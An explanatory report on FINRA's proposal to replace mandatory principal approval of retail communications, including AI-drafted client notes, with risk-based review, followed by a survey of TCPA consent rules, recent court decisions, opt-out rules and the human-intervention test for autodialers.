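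Under the current rule, the 380 factual notes need no advance approval. Whether the other 120 do depends on how much they differ from one another. If the tool writes a different note for each client, each note has one recipient and is correspondence, so the firm's procedures may allow it to go out before a principal has read it. If the tool puts the same three paragraphs about the fund into 100 notes and changes only the greeting, the firm has in substance sent 100 people a retail communication, which a principal should have approved first. Rule 2210 does not specify how alike two notes must be to count as the same communication.

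The tool could also pass the limit gradually. If it gave the same recommendation to six clients a day, it would reach the 26th client on the fifth day, even if no one at the firm had decided to run a campaign.

A cautious firm would have a principal approve all 120 notes in advance, which would take four hours a day at two minutes each. If the firm did not trust the tool to separate facts from recommendations, the principal would have to read all 500 notes, which would take almost 17 hours. The firm would then have to add at least two more principals or send fewer notes.

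Under the proposal, the firm could set priorities even if the notes were nearly identical. It might require the following:

- A principal approves the 20 notes about complicated products or past returns before the tool sends them.
- The 100 fund notes go out immediately, and the principal reads a random 20 of them the next day.
- The 380 factual notes also go out immediately, and the principal reads a random 19 of them the next day.

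The principal would read 59 notes, which would take about two hours. But suppose that two of the 100 fund notes each day are misleading. The chance that the principal's sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (80/100 × 79/99) ≈ 36 per cent.

After five days, the chance that sampling has found at least one misleading note rises to about 89 per cent. By then, 10 clients have received a misleading note. Sampling would therefore probably reveal a recurring fault within a week, and the firm could correct the tool, but too late for most of the clients affected. An attentive principal could stop every misleading note by reading all 100 fund notes before they went out, which would take another two hours and 40 minutes a day.

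FINRA might or might not accept this procedure as reasonable, and a brokerage and an examiner could disagree about it in good faith. The fund notes recommend a product and appear tailored to individuals, so two of the eight factors support closer review. But the fund is simple, and the firm may have tested the tool on thousands of old accounts before using it.

The firm can already use the same sampling procedure if each note is truly individual. The current rule therefore requires less review of a tool that varies its wording for every client than of one that repeats a standard paragraph, although a principal can check the standard paragraph far more easily. The proposal would make that difference less important, but it would also end the compulsory check on the standard paragraph, where one reading protects everyone who receives it.

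### Would investors lose protection?

FINRA concedes that its proposal may reduce oversight of some communications, but does not expect "any material loss of investor protections". It points out that the content standards would stay the same, and that firms would remain responsible for meeting them and would have to train and monitor their staff. The experience of FINRA's own staff also suggests that some communications pose much more risk to investors than others.

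The general content standards would stay the same, but a separate part of FINRA's proposal would delete several specific requirements for retail communications that recommend securities. Firms currently must have a reasonable basis for the recommendation, offer to provide supporting information, and disclose facts such as whether the person who prepared the communication has a financial interest in the security. FINRA would rely instead on the general duty to be fair and balanced and a specific ban on presenting past recommendations unfairly. Regulation Best Interest would still apply to recommendations to retail customers. But reviewers would have fewer specific items to check in an advertisement, and fewer advertisements would go to a reviewer before use.

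Firms have a reason to be careful because they remain responsible for their messages, and surveillance can stop a bad message from spreading further. But neither safeguard replaces a check that would have stopped the message before anyone acted on it.

FINRA's filing data cannot show how much approval now protects investors, because they include no unapproved material. FINRA does not estimate how many drafts principals correct or reject, or how many communications would lose advance approval under the proposal. Without those numbers, no one can calculate how many more misleading messages would reach investors.

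Firms and FINRA could collect better evidence. Firms could count the drafts that principals send back and record whether the faults were serious. FINRA could compare complaints about a firm's static posts, which need approval, with complaints about its interactive posts, which do not. The comparison would be imperfect because a firm may say different things in the two kinds of post. A trial would be more informative. Some firms could continue to approve everything while similar firms used risk-based review, and FINRA's staff could then check a random sample of messages from both groups without knowing which method each firm had used.

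The best argument for FINRA's view is that principals have limited time. Reviewing 100 advertisements for three minutes each takes a principal five hours. If 80 of them are harmless and can go out unread, the principal can spend 15 minutes on each of the other 20 in the same time and may catch faults that a quick reading would miss. Investors could therefore be better protected with fewer approvals.

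FINRA lists reduced principal review time among the proposal's savings, and also expects firms to review risky communications more rigorously. The closer review depends on firms letting principals use the saved time for it. A firm can keep part of that time as savings and use the rest for closer review. But a brokerage that used the change mainly to employ fewer principals would get the savings without the closer review.

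FINRA's view is plausible for simple, low-risk messages but unproven for the proposal as a whole. The proposal relies heavily on firms to sort their messages by risk, and a firm that misjudges its products may also misjudge which advertisements are risky. Most new members' filings were noncompliant, which is a reason to doubt that every firm can sort messages well from the start, though new members would still have to file their public advertisements in advance.

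### Comments on the proposal

FINRA accepted comments on Notice 26-14 until 11 September 2026. Several people who work in the field supported its general idea. Sean Mannello, who has experience reviewing communications, objected that the current rule often demands too uniform a level of review (*Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*). Matt Collins also expressed general support (*Matt Collins Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*).

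The most detailed criticism of the eight factors came from the International Council for Derivative Trading, which issues professional qualifications. The council supports risk-based review, but ICFDT (2026) argued that firms cannot properly apply the factor about the preparer's qualifications, because a supervisor often has only the preparer's own word for them. It predicted that firms would copy the factor into their manuals and then ignore it, which would create "the appearance of coverage". The other factors are easier to check. For example, a supervisor can see from an advertisement whether it quotes past returns.

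The problem is greater with AI because a model, a prompt and a template may all contribute to the text. ICFDT wants FINRA to specify that the relevant qualifications are those of the person who validated the output or supervised its validation, and that the firm should record who that was. Otherwise, it warned, firms will assess "whoever pressed the button". It also wants firms to give more weight to qualifications that an outside body can confirm and withdraw, and disclosed that it would benefit from a rule that gave weight to credentials. Its proposal to record the validator's name does not depend on that interest, and would restore some of the individual accountability that a principal's signature now provides.

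Other commenters looked beyond the approval step. In *Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Gupta, a specialist in the risks of financial models, argued that the important question is whether a firm can demonstrate control over the system that produces its communications, and that FINRA was asking the wrong one. In *Jaime Arroyave Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Arroyave strongly supported the change but found too little guidance on governing the technology. Arroyave also argued that supervision begins with capturing communications, since nobody can review a message the firm didn't record. Capturing them matters more under risk-based review, because a firm that reads messages only after sending them can review only those it kept.

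A year earlier, the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state securities regulators, had commented on a different request, Notice 25-07. In that July 2025 letter, NASAA (2025) warned that AI systems can "hallucinate" false or misleading information, and that firms might use technologies they had not fully understood, vetted or tested. NASAA wrote before FINRA proposed to end compulsory approval, so it was not judging that proposal. But if nobody read each message, firms would have to understand, vet and test these systems well.

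### A separate change on projections

In October 2026 the SEC approved a different amendment to Rule 2210, which allows brokerages to show investors projected performance and targeted returns in more circumstances. A firm must have policies to ensure that a projection is relevant to its intended audience, explain the assumptions and risks, and keep records of the source. Almazora reported that FINRA said such material should go only to investors with the resources and expertise to evaluate it, which generally rules out the mass market.

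The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA), whose members represent investors in disputes with brokerages, opposed that amendment, arguing that projections of future returns are inherently misleading in most circumstances. PIABA objected to what brokerages may tell investors, while Notice 26-14 is mainly about who checks the material first. But if the SEC approved both changes, a firm's own procedures could determine whether a principal saw a retail projection before investors did. The factor on performance data would favor requiring approval but would not compel the firm to do so.

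The projections amendment took nearly 10 years. FINRA first suggested the idea in February 2017 and proposed a narrower version in 2023. SEC staff approved that version in July 2024, but the commissioners suspended the approval within days to review it. FINRA filed again in February 2026. Notice 26-14 is at a much earlier stage because it only requests comment. FINRA would have to file a formal proposal and get SEC approval to change the approval requirement, so principals must continue to approve retail communications under the existing rule.

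### The UK's stricter rule for outside approvers

The UK has recently tightened one kind of approval. A business that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has not authorised generally cannot promote investments to the public unless an authorised firm approves the promotion. Until 2024, authorised firms could usually do this without special permission. The government and the FCA were concerned that some firms were approving promotions for products they did not understand well. Since 7 February 2024, under a rule known as the financial promotions gateway, a firm has needed the FCA's specific permission to approve promotions for unauthorised businesses, with exceptions that include companies in its own group.

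The comparison with FINRA's proposal is limited, because a UK approver may be vouching for an unregulated company that pays it for the service, while a principal reviews material from a regulated brokerage. An authorised UK firm does not need to go through the gateway to issue its own promotions. Still, approval may achieve little if the approver lacks the necessary knowledge, a weakness that also appears in FINRA's filing data. The gateway addresses this by requiring the FCA to assess a firm's competence before letting it approve other businesses' promotions. FINRA already tests its principals by examination, and under its proposal their firms would decide how often to use them.

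## Consent before automated calls and texts under the TCPA

The TCPA and the FCC's rules specify which automated calls need the recipient's consent and what form that consent must take.

### Which calls need consent

The Act's consent requirement applies to the use of autodialers and of artificial or prerecorded voices. The Act defines an autodialer as a device that can store or produce numbers using a random or sequential number generator, and dial them. The FCC says artificial voices include AI-generated ones. Someone who dials a number by hand and speaks live needs no consent under this part of the Act, which also doesn't cover emails.

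A caller needs consent to call a mobile phone using an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice. A call to a residential landline needs consent only if the caller uses an artificial or prerecorded voice. A company can therefore autodial landlines and connect whoever answers to a live salesperson, although other rules limit such calls. The Act also restricts using either technology to call emergency lines, patients' rooms in hospitals, and any service that charges the recipient for the call.

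The FCC treats a text as a call. A text normally has no voice, so it needs consent only if the sender uses an autodialer.

The FCC's rules (eCFR, *Delivery restrictions*) require a stricter form of consent for telemarketing, which means a call or message intended to encourage someone to buy, rent or invest. The FCC calls everything else informational.

| Type of call | To a mobile phone | To a residential landline |
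|---|---|---|
| Informational, autodialed, no recorded voice | Prior express consent | No consent needed |
| Informational, artificial or prerecorded voice | Prior express consent | No consent needed for up to three calls in 30 days |
| Telemarketing, autodialed, no recorded voice | Prior express written consent | No consent needed, but do-not-call rules apply |
| Telemarketing, artificial or prerecorded voice | Prior express written consent | Prior express written consent |

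One added sentence can change the type of consent a message needs. A garage's recorded message that a car is ready to collect is informational, but if it also offers a discount on tyres, it includes an advertisement and the garage needs written consent. Similarly, under Rule 2210, adding a promotional headline to a factual notice to investors can mean that a principal must approve it.

Charities and other tax-exempt nonprofits need only ordinary consent for telemarketing calls to mobiles, and so do healthcare bodies sending healthcare messages.

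Some automated calls to mobiles need no consent. Anyone may make a call in an emergency that affects people's health or safety. Delivery companies may announce a package, banks may warn of fraud, and healthcare providers may send appointment reminders or lab results, as long as the recipient doesn't pay for the call or text. The FCC attaches detailed conditions to these exemptions, including limits on what a message may contain and how often it may be sent. A delivery company may generally send one notification per package. The notification may not include advertising, and if it is a text, it is usually limited to 160 characters. A healthcare provider may send a patient up to one message a day and three a week.

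### What a signature covers

The Act does not define "prior express consent". In 1992 the FCC took the view that people consent to calls when they give out a number as one on which they wish to be reached. Written consent is more demanding. The agreement must:

- bear the recipient's signature, which may be electronic;
- clearly authorise the seller to send advertisements or telemarketing messages using an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice;
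- include the telephone number that the seller may use;
- disclose clearly and conspicuously that signing authorises these calls, and that nobody has to sign in order to buy anything.

The agreement does not have to say how many messages will follow, what they will offer or when they will stop. If a shopper signs a furniture shop's form in January and the shop then sends two automated texts a week, that one signature will cover 104 texts by the end of the year. If a brokerage sent its retail customers 104 different promotional texts, a principal would have to approve each one before it was sent.

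The FCC requires a recorded message to begin by identifying the business responsible and to give a telephone number. A recorded sales message must also offer, within two seconds of the identification, an automated way to opt out. But nobody has to check that the price is correct or that the advertised product exists. Consent does not depend on who writes the messages, so a form that a customer signed when a marketing department wrote them still applies after the business hands the job to software.

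Once recipients have signed, their main control over automated calls and texts is the right to revoke consent. The value of the signature therefore depends heavily on how easily they can revoke it.

### The do-not-call registry

A separate part of the Act instead lets companies make sales calls until the recipient objects. People can object to nearly all such calls at once by putting their number on the national do-not-call registry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has run the registry since 2003. Registrations were set to expire after five years, but according to the FTC, Congress abolished the limit in 2008, before any had expired.

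The National Do Not Call Registry applies whatever technology the caller uses, including when a salesperson dials by hand. A company may still call a registered number if the person has signed an agreement to be contacted, bought something from the company in the past 18 months, or made an enquiry in the past three months. A person who receives more than one unlawful call from the same company within 12 months can sue for up to $500 a call.

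Under the TCPA's do-not-call provisions, a company has a defence if it took due care to set up reasonable procedures for preventing prohibited calls. The Act offers no such defence for robocalls made without consent, so the caller is responsible for each one. FINRA's proposed standard resembles the do-not-call provisions in that it would hold a firm responsible for the quality of its procedures.

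### A campaign of 10,000 calls

Suppose a company plays a recorded sales pitch to mobile phones 10,000 times and has consent from none of the recipients. At $500 for each violation, it owes

10,000 × $500 = $5 million.

At the maximum rate for knowing or wilful violations, it could owe

10,000 × $1,500 = $15 million.

The lower figure is almost six times the $850,000 that FINRA fined M1 Finance for a campaign that lasted more than three years. If the calls cost two cents each, the company that made them spent $200 in total.

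The total depends on the number of calls, so calling 1,000 people 10 times each creates the same liability as calling 10,000 people once each. A company with valid consent for 9,500 of those 10,000 calls would owe damages only for the other 500, which come to $250,000 unless the court increased the award.

Few companies would pay these sums if every recipient had to sue alone. If 20 people each sued over one call, the company would owe them $10,000 in all. Class actions, in which one recipient sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, are the larger threat. A standard written consent form makes them easier to decide, because the court can examine one document and apply the answer to the whole class. If the company relies on consent given in 10,000 separate conversations, the court may have to consider what each person said.

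### The end of one-to-one consent

Many people give consent on websites that compare prices for insurance, loans or home repairs. The small print on a single form may authorise calls from a long list of "marketing partners". In December 2023 the FCC adopted a new definition of written consent to stop this. Each signature would have covered only one named seller, and the calls would have had to relate to the subject of the website.

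The rule never took effect because the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck it down in *Insurance Marketing Coalition v. FCC* on 24 January 2025, three days before companies had to comply. The court held that the FCC had exceeded its authority, because Congress required "prior express consent" and, under the ordinary meaning of those words, a person can consent to calls from several companies or to calls about an unrelated subject. The FCC's rules have since returned to the older definition.

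The court's reading of "consent" is natural enough. If a homeowner tells a builder "have your plumber and your electrician ring me", both tradesmen have permission. The FCC was concerned that a visitor to a comparison site may not realise how many companies are on the consent list. The disclosure on the form must still be clear and conspicuous, but one signature can again allow many companies to send many messages.

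### McLaughlin and the FCC's loss of deference

Five months later the Supreme Court made the rest of the FCC's rules easier to challenge. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp.* (2025), a chiropractic practice had sued a healthcare company over unsolicited fax advertisements, which the TCPA also restricts. While the case was pending, the FCC ruled that the Act does not cover faxes received through an online service, and the lower courts treated that ruling as binding. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a trial court hearing such a suit must interpret the Act for itself and give the FCC's view appropriate respect, but need not follow it.

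The decision extended a change the court began a year earlier in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, when it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. A company sued for breaking an FCC rule can now argue that the rule misreads the Act, even if the rule is decades old.

McLaughlin can also help recipients. The chiropractic practice received the faxes, and it won the right to argue that the FCC had interpreted the Act too narrowly. But the best-known decisions to rely on the case so far have favoured callers.

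### Bradford and the return of oral consent

Radley Bradford hired a Texas pest-control company, Sovereign Pest Control, to treat his home. He put his mobile number on the service agreement, later explaining that this was in case the company "needed to get in contact" with him. Sovereign called him with recorded messages asking him to schedule a "renewal inspection". Bradford scheduled the inspections and renewed his plan four times. He then sued for himself and other customers, arguing that the messages were telemarketing and that he had never given written consent. He sought $1,500 for each of 24 calls, or $36,000, plus damages for the class, according to Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA*.

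The trial court decided that the calls were not telemarketing, so ordinary consent was enough. On 25 February 2026, the Fifth Circuit reached the same result on broader grounds in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX, Incorporated*. It did not decide whether the calls were telemarketing, because it concluded that the Act requires the same consent either way. Citing McLaughlin, the court read the statute without deferring to the FCC. The Act requires "prior express consent" and does not mention writing. A legal dictionary from 1990, the year before Congress passed the Act, defined express consent as consent given directly, by voice or in writing. The court therefore concluded that the FCC could not require a signature for sales calls.

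The judges also had to decide whether Bradford had consented to these particular calls. He had apparently expected appointment reminders. They concluded that his consent covered the calls because he had not limited them when he gave his number and had never objected to them. They added that his four renewals supported this conclusion.

The first part of this reasoning is stronger than the second. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress referred to permission "in writing or otherwise", which suggests it knew express permission could be oral. But under the same dictionary definition, express consent requires "no inference or implication", and the judges seem to have drawn an inference when they used Bradford's later conduct to interpret what he had agreed to. Bradford argued that giving out a number is only implied consent, but he raised the point too late, and the court rejected it anyway.

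A defender of the FCC could also say that the signature rule is about how to prove consent. Congress told the FCC to write regulations to implement the Act, and a signature is reliable proof of consent. The Fifth Circuit mentioned the FCC's power to make regulations but did not discuss whether that power could support a rule about evidence. Another court might consider that question and reach a different decision.

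*Bradford* binds federal trial courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but the federal trial court in Maryland agreed with it on 20 March 2026 in *Bradley v. Dentalplans.com*. According to Mintz's *Bradford and Bradley* (2026), the judge had already let the case proceed as a class action and refused to rule for the defendant. On reconsideration, the judge held that the plaintiff's oral consent was enough, ruled for the defendant and decertified the class.

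Not all courts have accepted this approach. Wernick (2026) describes the federal appeals courts as divided over written consent. *TCPA Reset* (Bond and Ricci, 2026) reports that other circuits either follow the FCC's framework or interpret express consent themselves. Courts had widely applied the written-consent rule since 2012, but a decision from before McLaughlin is weak evidence of how the same court would rule now that it must interpret the Act independently.

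A national company would be unwise to stop using written consent forms, because state laws may still require written consent and calls often cross state lines. Bond and Ricci also advise companies that rely on oral consent to document it in a way that someone else can verify. A signed form provides that record, while an unrecorded conversation can leave the company and the customer disputing what was said.

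The FCC also requires a signed agreement when a company relies on permission to call a number on the do-not-call registry. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog, says the reasoning in Bradford should apply there too, but recommends caution until a court addresses the question.

### Whether a text is a telephone call

Recipients of unwanted marketing texts have often sued under the do-not-call provisions because they don't have to prove that the sender used an autodialer. The relevant clause lets a person sue after receiving more than one "telephone call" that violates the rules. The FCC has long said that the term includes texts. After McLaughlin, trial courts split on the question, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Some allowed the suits to continue, while others held that a text is not a telephone call.

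On 14 July 2026, in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, the Seventh Circuit held that people cannot use this clause to sue over texts. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on the question since McLaughlin. The Act's wording gives some support to that view, because its definition of a telephone solicitation covers "a telephone call or message", while the clause on private suits mentions only a call. But a reader in 1991 would hardly have thought about texts, and an unwanted text can interrupt someone much as a call does.

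The ruling applies only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and Eichhorn and Desilme (2026) warned companies that the consent requirement for automated messages and state laws on marketing texts remain in force. A shop in Chicago that autodials texts without consent can still owe $500 for each one. But if it sends those texts without an autodialer to numbers on the do-not-call registry, the recipients can no longer bring a federal do-not-call claim.

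Companies elsewhere are making the same argument. In October 2026 a California woman sued the property listings company Zillow over unwanted texts. The same day, Zillow asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its texts were not calls and were merely informational, according to Law360's *Zillow Seeks Dismissal Of Fresh TCPA Class Action Over Texts*.

### How a recipient withdraws consent

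In 2015 the FCC confirmed that people could revoke consent in any reasonable way, and in 2024 it turned this into a detailed rule. Replying "stop" to a text, pressing a key during a recorded call, or using the caller's opt-out website or phone number always counted as revoking consent. Other methods, such as a voicemail or an email, could count depending on the circumstances. The caller had 10 business days to comply.

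The 2024 rule also contained a "revoke all" provision. If a customer opted out of one kind of message, the company would have to stop every automated call and text that needed consent, including those on unrelated subjects. Banks objected that an opt-out sent to one department would have to reach all the others. The FCC postponed the provision until April 2026. *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), an FCC order of 6 January, postponed it again until 31 January 2027. The FCC was already considering whether to change the provision and did not want companies to pay for systems they might never need.

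The FCC replaced "revoke all" before it took effect. An FCC order released on 1 October 2026 and effective 25 November made two main changes to revocation, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026).

A company may treat an opt-out from an informational message as applying only to that category of message. If a bank customer replies "stop" to a payment reminder, the bank can stop the reminders but keep sending login codes. An opt-out from a marketing message ends consent to all automated marketing from that company.

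Second, a company may now limit opt-outs to one or more of three methods: a voice or keypress system during the call, a standard word such as "stop" in reply to a text, or a website or telephone number for opt-outs. It must disclose its chosen method clearly in the call or text, and it can then ignore requests made any other way. For example, if a gym uses its automated texts to tell members to opt out by replying "stop", it can keep texting a member who instead asks the receptionist to end the texts. Under the old rule, that request may have revoked consent.

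The FCC gave its reasons in the September 2026 draft of that order, again titled *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991*. It thought "revoke all" could cut people off from fraud alerts or power-cut warnings they wanted. The American Bankers Association had cited a survey in which 62 per cent of respondents worried about losing messages such as fraud alerts from their bank. The rule had not yet taken effect, so the survey could not measure how often people would actually have missed an alert. The FCC also expected companies to process standard requests faster than ones that staff must read and interpret.

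No commenter opposed changing "revoke all", and consumer groups supported both changes in principle. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) wanted companies that offer category-specific opt-outs to have to tell people that the opt-out was limited and give them an automated way to stop everything. The FCC deferred a decision on requiring the automated method and has asked for comments on whether to require a single "revoke all" option. It has also asked for comments on a joint proposal from the NCLC and two industry groups that would cut the normal time limit for honouring a request to seven business days.

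Under the draft, some people would have to opt out more than once, a burden it called minimal. That is probably true for a customer who receives two categories of message. But a company that divided its messages into 12 categories could require 12 separate requests, and the recipient might not know what the categories were. The NCLC's condition would largely solve this problem at little cost to a company that already automates its opt-outs.

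### Robocalls, lawsuits and unpaid fines

Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reported in November 2026 that Americans still receive billions of illegal robocalls a month. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received more than 50 billion robocalls in 2024, including lawful ones such as reminders. Robocall complaints to the FTC fell from 3.4 million in the year to September 2021 to about 1.1 million in the year to September 2024. This may be because people receive fewer bad calls, or because they have stopped answering or reporting them. The FCC still receives more complaints about illegal robocalls than about anything else.

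In 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the FCC had ordered robocallers to pay $208.4 million since 2015 but had collected only $6,790. The FCC must rely on the Justice Department to sue for unpaid fines, and many of the callers are abroad or have no money. In 2023 the FCC imposed a record fine of nearly $300 million on a network that had made more than five billion calls about car warranties in three months. Even if the network paid in full, the fine would come to about six cents a call, compared with the $500 that a recipient can claim in court.

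Private suits are a more serious threat to companies with a known address and a bank account. The law firm Skadden (2026) wrote that do-not-call cases over texts had "flooded" the federal courts, and expected Steidinger to help reduce their number. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief in that case urging the result the court reached. Businesses complain that some plaintiffs set traps for them. One trade group told the FCC that people deliberately ignored simple opt-out instructions and replied with ambiguous phrases, so that they could sue when the software failed to recognise those phrases.

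Consumer advocates instead see the volume of calls as a reason for stronger enforcement. The NCLC has long argued that private suits are essential because government agencies cannot pursue every offender, and that telephone companies should do more to keep illegal calls off their networks. If the FCC rarely collects its fines, weakening private suits removes the penalty lawful businesses have most reason to fear.

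The two sides are largely describing different callers. A fraudster who sells fake warranties from overseas will not ask for a signature, whatever the FCC requires, so stricter consent rules do little to stop the fraud. Blocking the calls may do more. Telephone companies must file their plans for stopping illegal calls in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. When it proposed stricter filing rules in July, the FCC (2026) noted that a company removed from the database can no longer take part in US phone networks. A pest-control company or a furniture shop, by contrast, will probably adjust its calls to whatever consent the courts require.

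The total number of robocalls is therefore a poor measure of whether consent works, because it includes both callers who respond to the law and those who don't. A better test would look only at identifiable businesses, and Steidinger makes one possible because recipients in three states have lost a federal claim that people elsewhere may still have. If marketing texts to registered numbers rise faster in Illinois than in neighbouring states where the claim survives, private suits were probably holding them back. Researchers would have to allow for differences in state law and for national companies that send the same texts everywhere.

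## When a human must start or steer each call

The TCPA does not require consent for live calls that someone dials by hand, so a company without consent has a good reason to put a person somewhere in the dialing process. Regulators and courts have had to decide how much that person must do.

### The human intervention test

The Act's definition of an autodialer refers to a random or sequential number generator but does not mention people. In 2003 the FCC considered whether the definition covered predictive dialers, which call through a list of numbers and use algorithms to predict when someone will answer and a salesperson will be free. The FCC decided that these machines could be autodialers even though they may not generate any numbers, reasoning that the basic function of an autodialer was to "dial numbers without human intervention".

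The FCC did not specify how much human intervention would take a system outside the definition of an autodialer. Setting up a machine and switching it on could not be enough, because every machine needs a person to do that. In 2015 the FCC repeated that an autodialer's basic function was dialing without human intervention, but declined to say that a device unable to do this was not an autodialer. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found these positions hard to reconcile. In March 2018 it set aside the FCC's treatment of the definition, partly because the FCC's reading seemed to cover every smartphone.

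Other courts looked at when the person acted. In *Blow v. Bijora* (2017), staff wrote a text message, decided when to send it and pressed a button, and software then sent it to hundreds or thousands of phones. The Seventh Circuit held that the system was an autodialer because nobody had to do anything when the software sent the messages. Some trial courts disregarded people who had loaded the numbers beforehand or who stood by to talk to whoever answered. In *Marks v. Crunch San Diego* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that a device could be an autodialer even if people picked and loaded the numbers, wrote the message and scheduled it, as Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *Split Among Federal Appellate Courts on Autodialer Definition Deepens* (2020).

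In *Blow*, one press of a button sent a batch of messages. Companies that wanted to stay outside the definition had a worker start each call separately.

### Hilton's clickers

Hilton Grand Vacations, which sells timeshares, called Melanie Glasser's mobile phone 13 times without her consent. Its system for mobile phones worked as follows:

1. A marketing team set criteria each week for the customers it wanted to reach, and software picked out the matching records.
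2. The software showed a worker a customer's name and telephone number, with a button labelled "make call".
3. The worker clicked the button, and a server dialed the number.
4. The software worked out whether it had reached a person, an answering machine or a busy signal.
5. If a person answered, the software transferred the call to a sales agent.

The worker who clicked, called a "clicker agent", did not talk to the customer. The two sides disagreed about how much the clicker decided. Hilton's expert testified that clickers could choose whether to make each call and set the pace by watching whether sales agents were free. The National Consumer Law Center (2019), in a brief supporting Glasser, cited testimony from the system's manufacturer that clickers could not skip a number and had to either click or stop working.

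The trial judge did not think the disagreement mattered. Glasser's own expert accepted that the server would not dial a number until somebody clicked. In *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations Company, LLC* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida treated that click as an integral part of the call, even though a computer then dialed the number.

The Eleventh Circuit affirmed the decision in January 2020. In *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations Company, LLC* (2020), Judge Sutton gave two separate reasons why Hilton's system fell outside the definition. It called people on a customer list instead of generating random or sequential numbers, and it could not dial without a person. "An employee's choice initiates every call," he wrote. He compared the clicker to someone who tells a smartphone to dial a stored contact, which nobody would describe as automatic dialing. One judge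 read the number generator clause differently and dissented in part, but she agreed with the result for Hilton.

The smartphone comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who tap a contact have usually decided whom to call and why, and they expect to do the talking. Hilton's software chose the customer, and if the manufacturer's testimony was right, the clicker could decide only whether to keep working. A colleague then talked to the customer.

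The same decision shows that a recorded voice needs consent however the caller dials, even if a person clicks to start each call. A Pennsylvania student loan agency had called another plaintiff, Tabitha Evans, 35 times using equipment that dialed from a list. The agency won on the autodialer question, but it had played recorded messages in 13 of those calls after she told it to stop. The court upheld triple damages for those 13 calls, which using a clicker would not have prevented.

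### The Human Call Initiator

Debt collectors have used a similar product, LiveVox's Human Call Initiator. A person called a "clicker" launches each call, and a "closer" talks to anyone who answers.

Judge Bumb considered this product in *Collins v. National Student Loan Program* (2018). The loan agency had called Maurice Collins's mobile phone 206 times in about nine months and had continued after he asked it to stop. Collins argued that the clickers exercised no discretion because their screen had no decline, next or skip button, so they simply clicked through the list.

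Bumb conceded that the human's role "may seem minimal", but every court to examine the question had found it sufficient. The software could not dial until the clicker clicked, so it was not an autodialer. Collins also argued that this software and the agency's automatic dialer for landlines were modes of a single system. Bumb rejected this because the agency ran them on separate servers with separate software, and the test in her circuit was what equipment could do at present, without modification.

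In California, Judge Wright reached the same result in *Michele Ammons v. Diversified Adjustment Service, Inc* (2019), where a collector had called a woman's mobile phone 77 times in 73 days. The clickers in this case did make one small decision, checking that a closer was free before launching a call so that the recipient was less likely to answer and hear nothing. Ammons argued that the clickers shouldn't count because LiveVox had inserted "an unnecessary person" to avoid the Act. Wright answered that an autodialer must be able to dial automatically, and this system could not.

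Wright had to follow *Marks*, under which a system can be an autodialer even if a person turns it on or triggers it. He held that clicking to start each call went far beyond triggering a system that then ran on its own. In *Meier v. Allied Interstate* (2020), another California court accepted that the Human Call Initiator could store numbers as the Act required. The collector still won because each call needed a person, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Call Equipment That Requires Human Intervention Is Not an ATDS* (2020).

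One physical click per call was enough for these courts. The person clicking did not have to choose the number, know whether the recipient had consented, or speak.

### Texts that people send one at a time

Texting companies built "peer-to-peer" platforms on the same principle. An organisation loads its contacts and a script, and a staff member or volunteer sends each text individually. In 2018 the P2P Alliance, a coalition of providers and users, asked the FCC to confirm that such texts were not autodialed. The NAACP and Vote.org were among its supporters.

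The FCC's consumer bureau largely agreed in June 2020. Its ruling, *P2P Alliance Petition for Clarification* (2020), held that a platform is not an autodialer if it cannot send a text without a person "actively and affirmatively manually dialing each one". The number of texts people send through the platform does not determine whether it is an autodialer.

The Alliance had emphasised that senders could edit the script or write their own message, which would give them more control than Hilton's clickers had. But the bureau did not require that senders be able to do this. A volunteer who sends the same script 1,000 times without reading it meets the bureau's test, as long as each text requires a separate manual action.

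NCLC had argued that people were sending so many texts so quickly that their individual involvement was "so vanishingly small as to be meaningless". It predicted that telemarketers would move to these platforms to evade the Act. The bureau replied that Congress had restricted certain technologies and had not tried to stop every unwanted call, so a caller who avoided those technologies was not evading the Act.

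A month later, the National Consumer Law Center (2020) and other consumer groups asked the full FCC to review the ruling. In their *Consumer Groups Application for Review P2P*, they argued that the bureau had implicitly relied on claims about the platforms' level of automation that the record did not support. But the bureau had declined to rule on any actual platform because it lacked the facts. A company that relies on the ruling may therefore still have to prove that its software works as the Alliance described.

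### Operators who play recorded clips

A telemarketer using soundboard technology listens to the customer and responds by playing recorded clips instead of speaking. If the customer asks about the price, the telemarketer plays the clip about the price. Because a person steers the conversation but the customer hears recordings, the legal question is whether the call is live or recorded.

Separately from the TCPA, an FTC regulation restricts recorded sales calls. In September 2009, FTC staff wrote in an informal letter that the regulation did not cover soundboard calls, because the technology allowed a two-way conversation. According to JD Supra, the staff reasoned that a live agent controlled what the customer heard in response.

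Complaints then began to accumulate. People reported that they got inappropriate answers, that no live person stepped in when they asked for one, and that some calls ended when they asked a question. The FTC also learned that operators were often "juggling multiple calls at once". An operator can do this with clips, because one recording can play while the operator listens to somebody else, but nobody can hold several separate conversations at once in their own voice. The staff drew this contrast when they changed their minds, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Reverses Course on Soundboard Technology* (2016).

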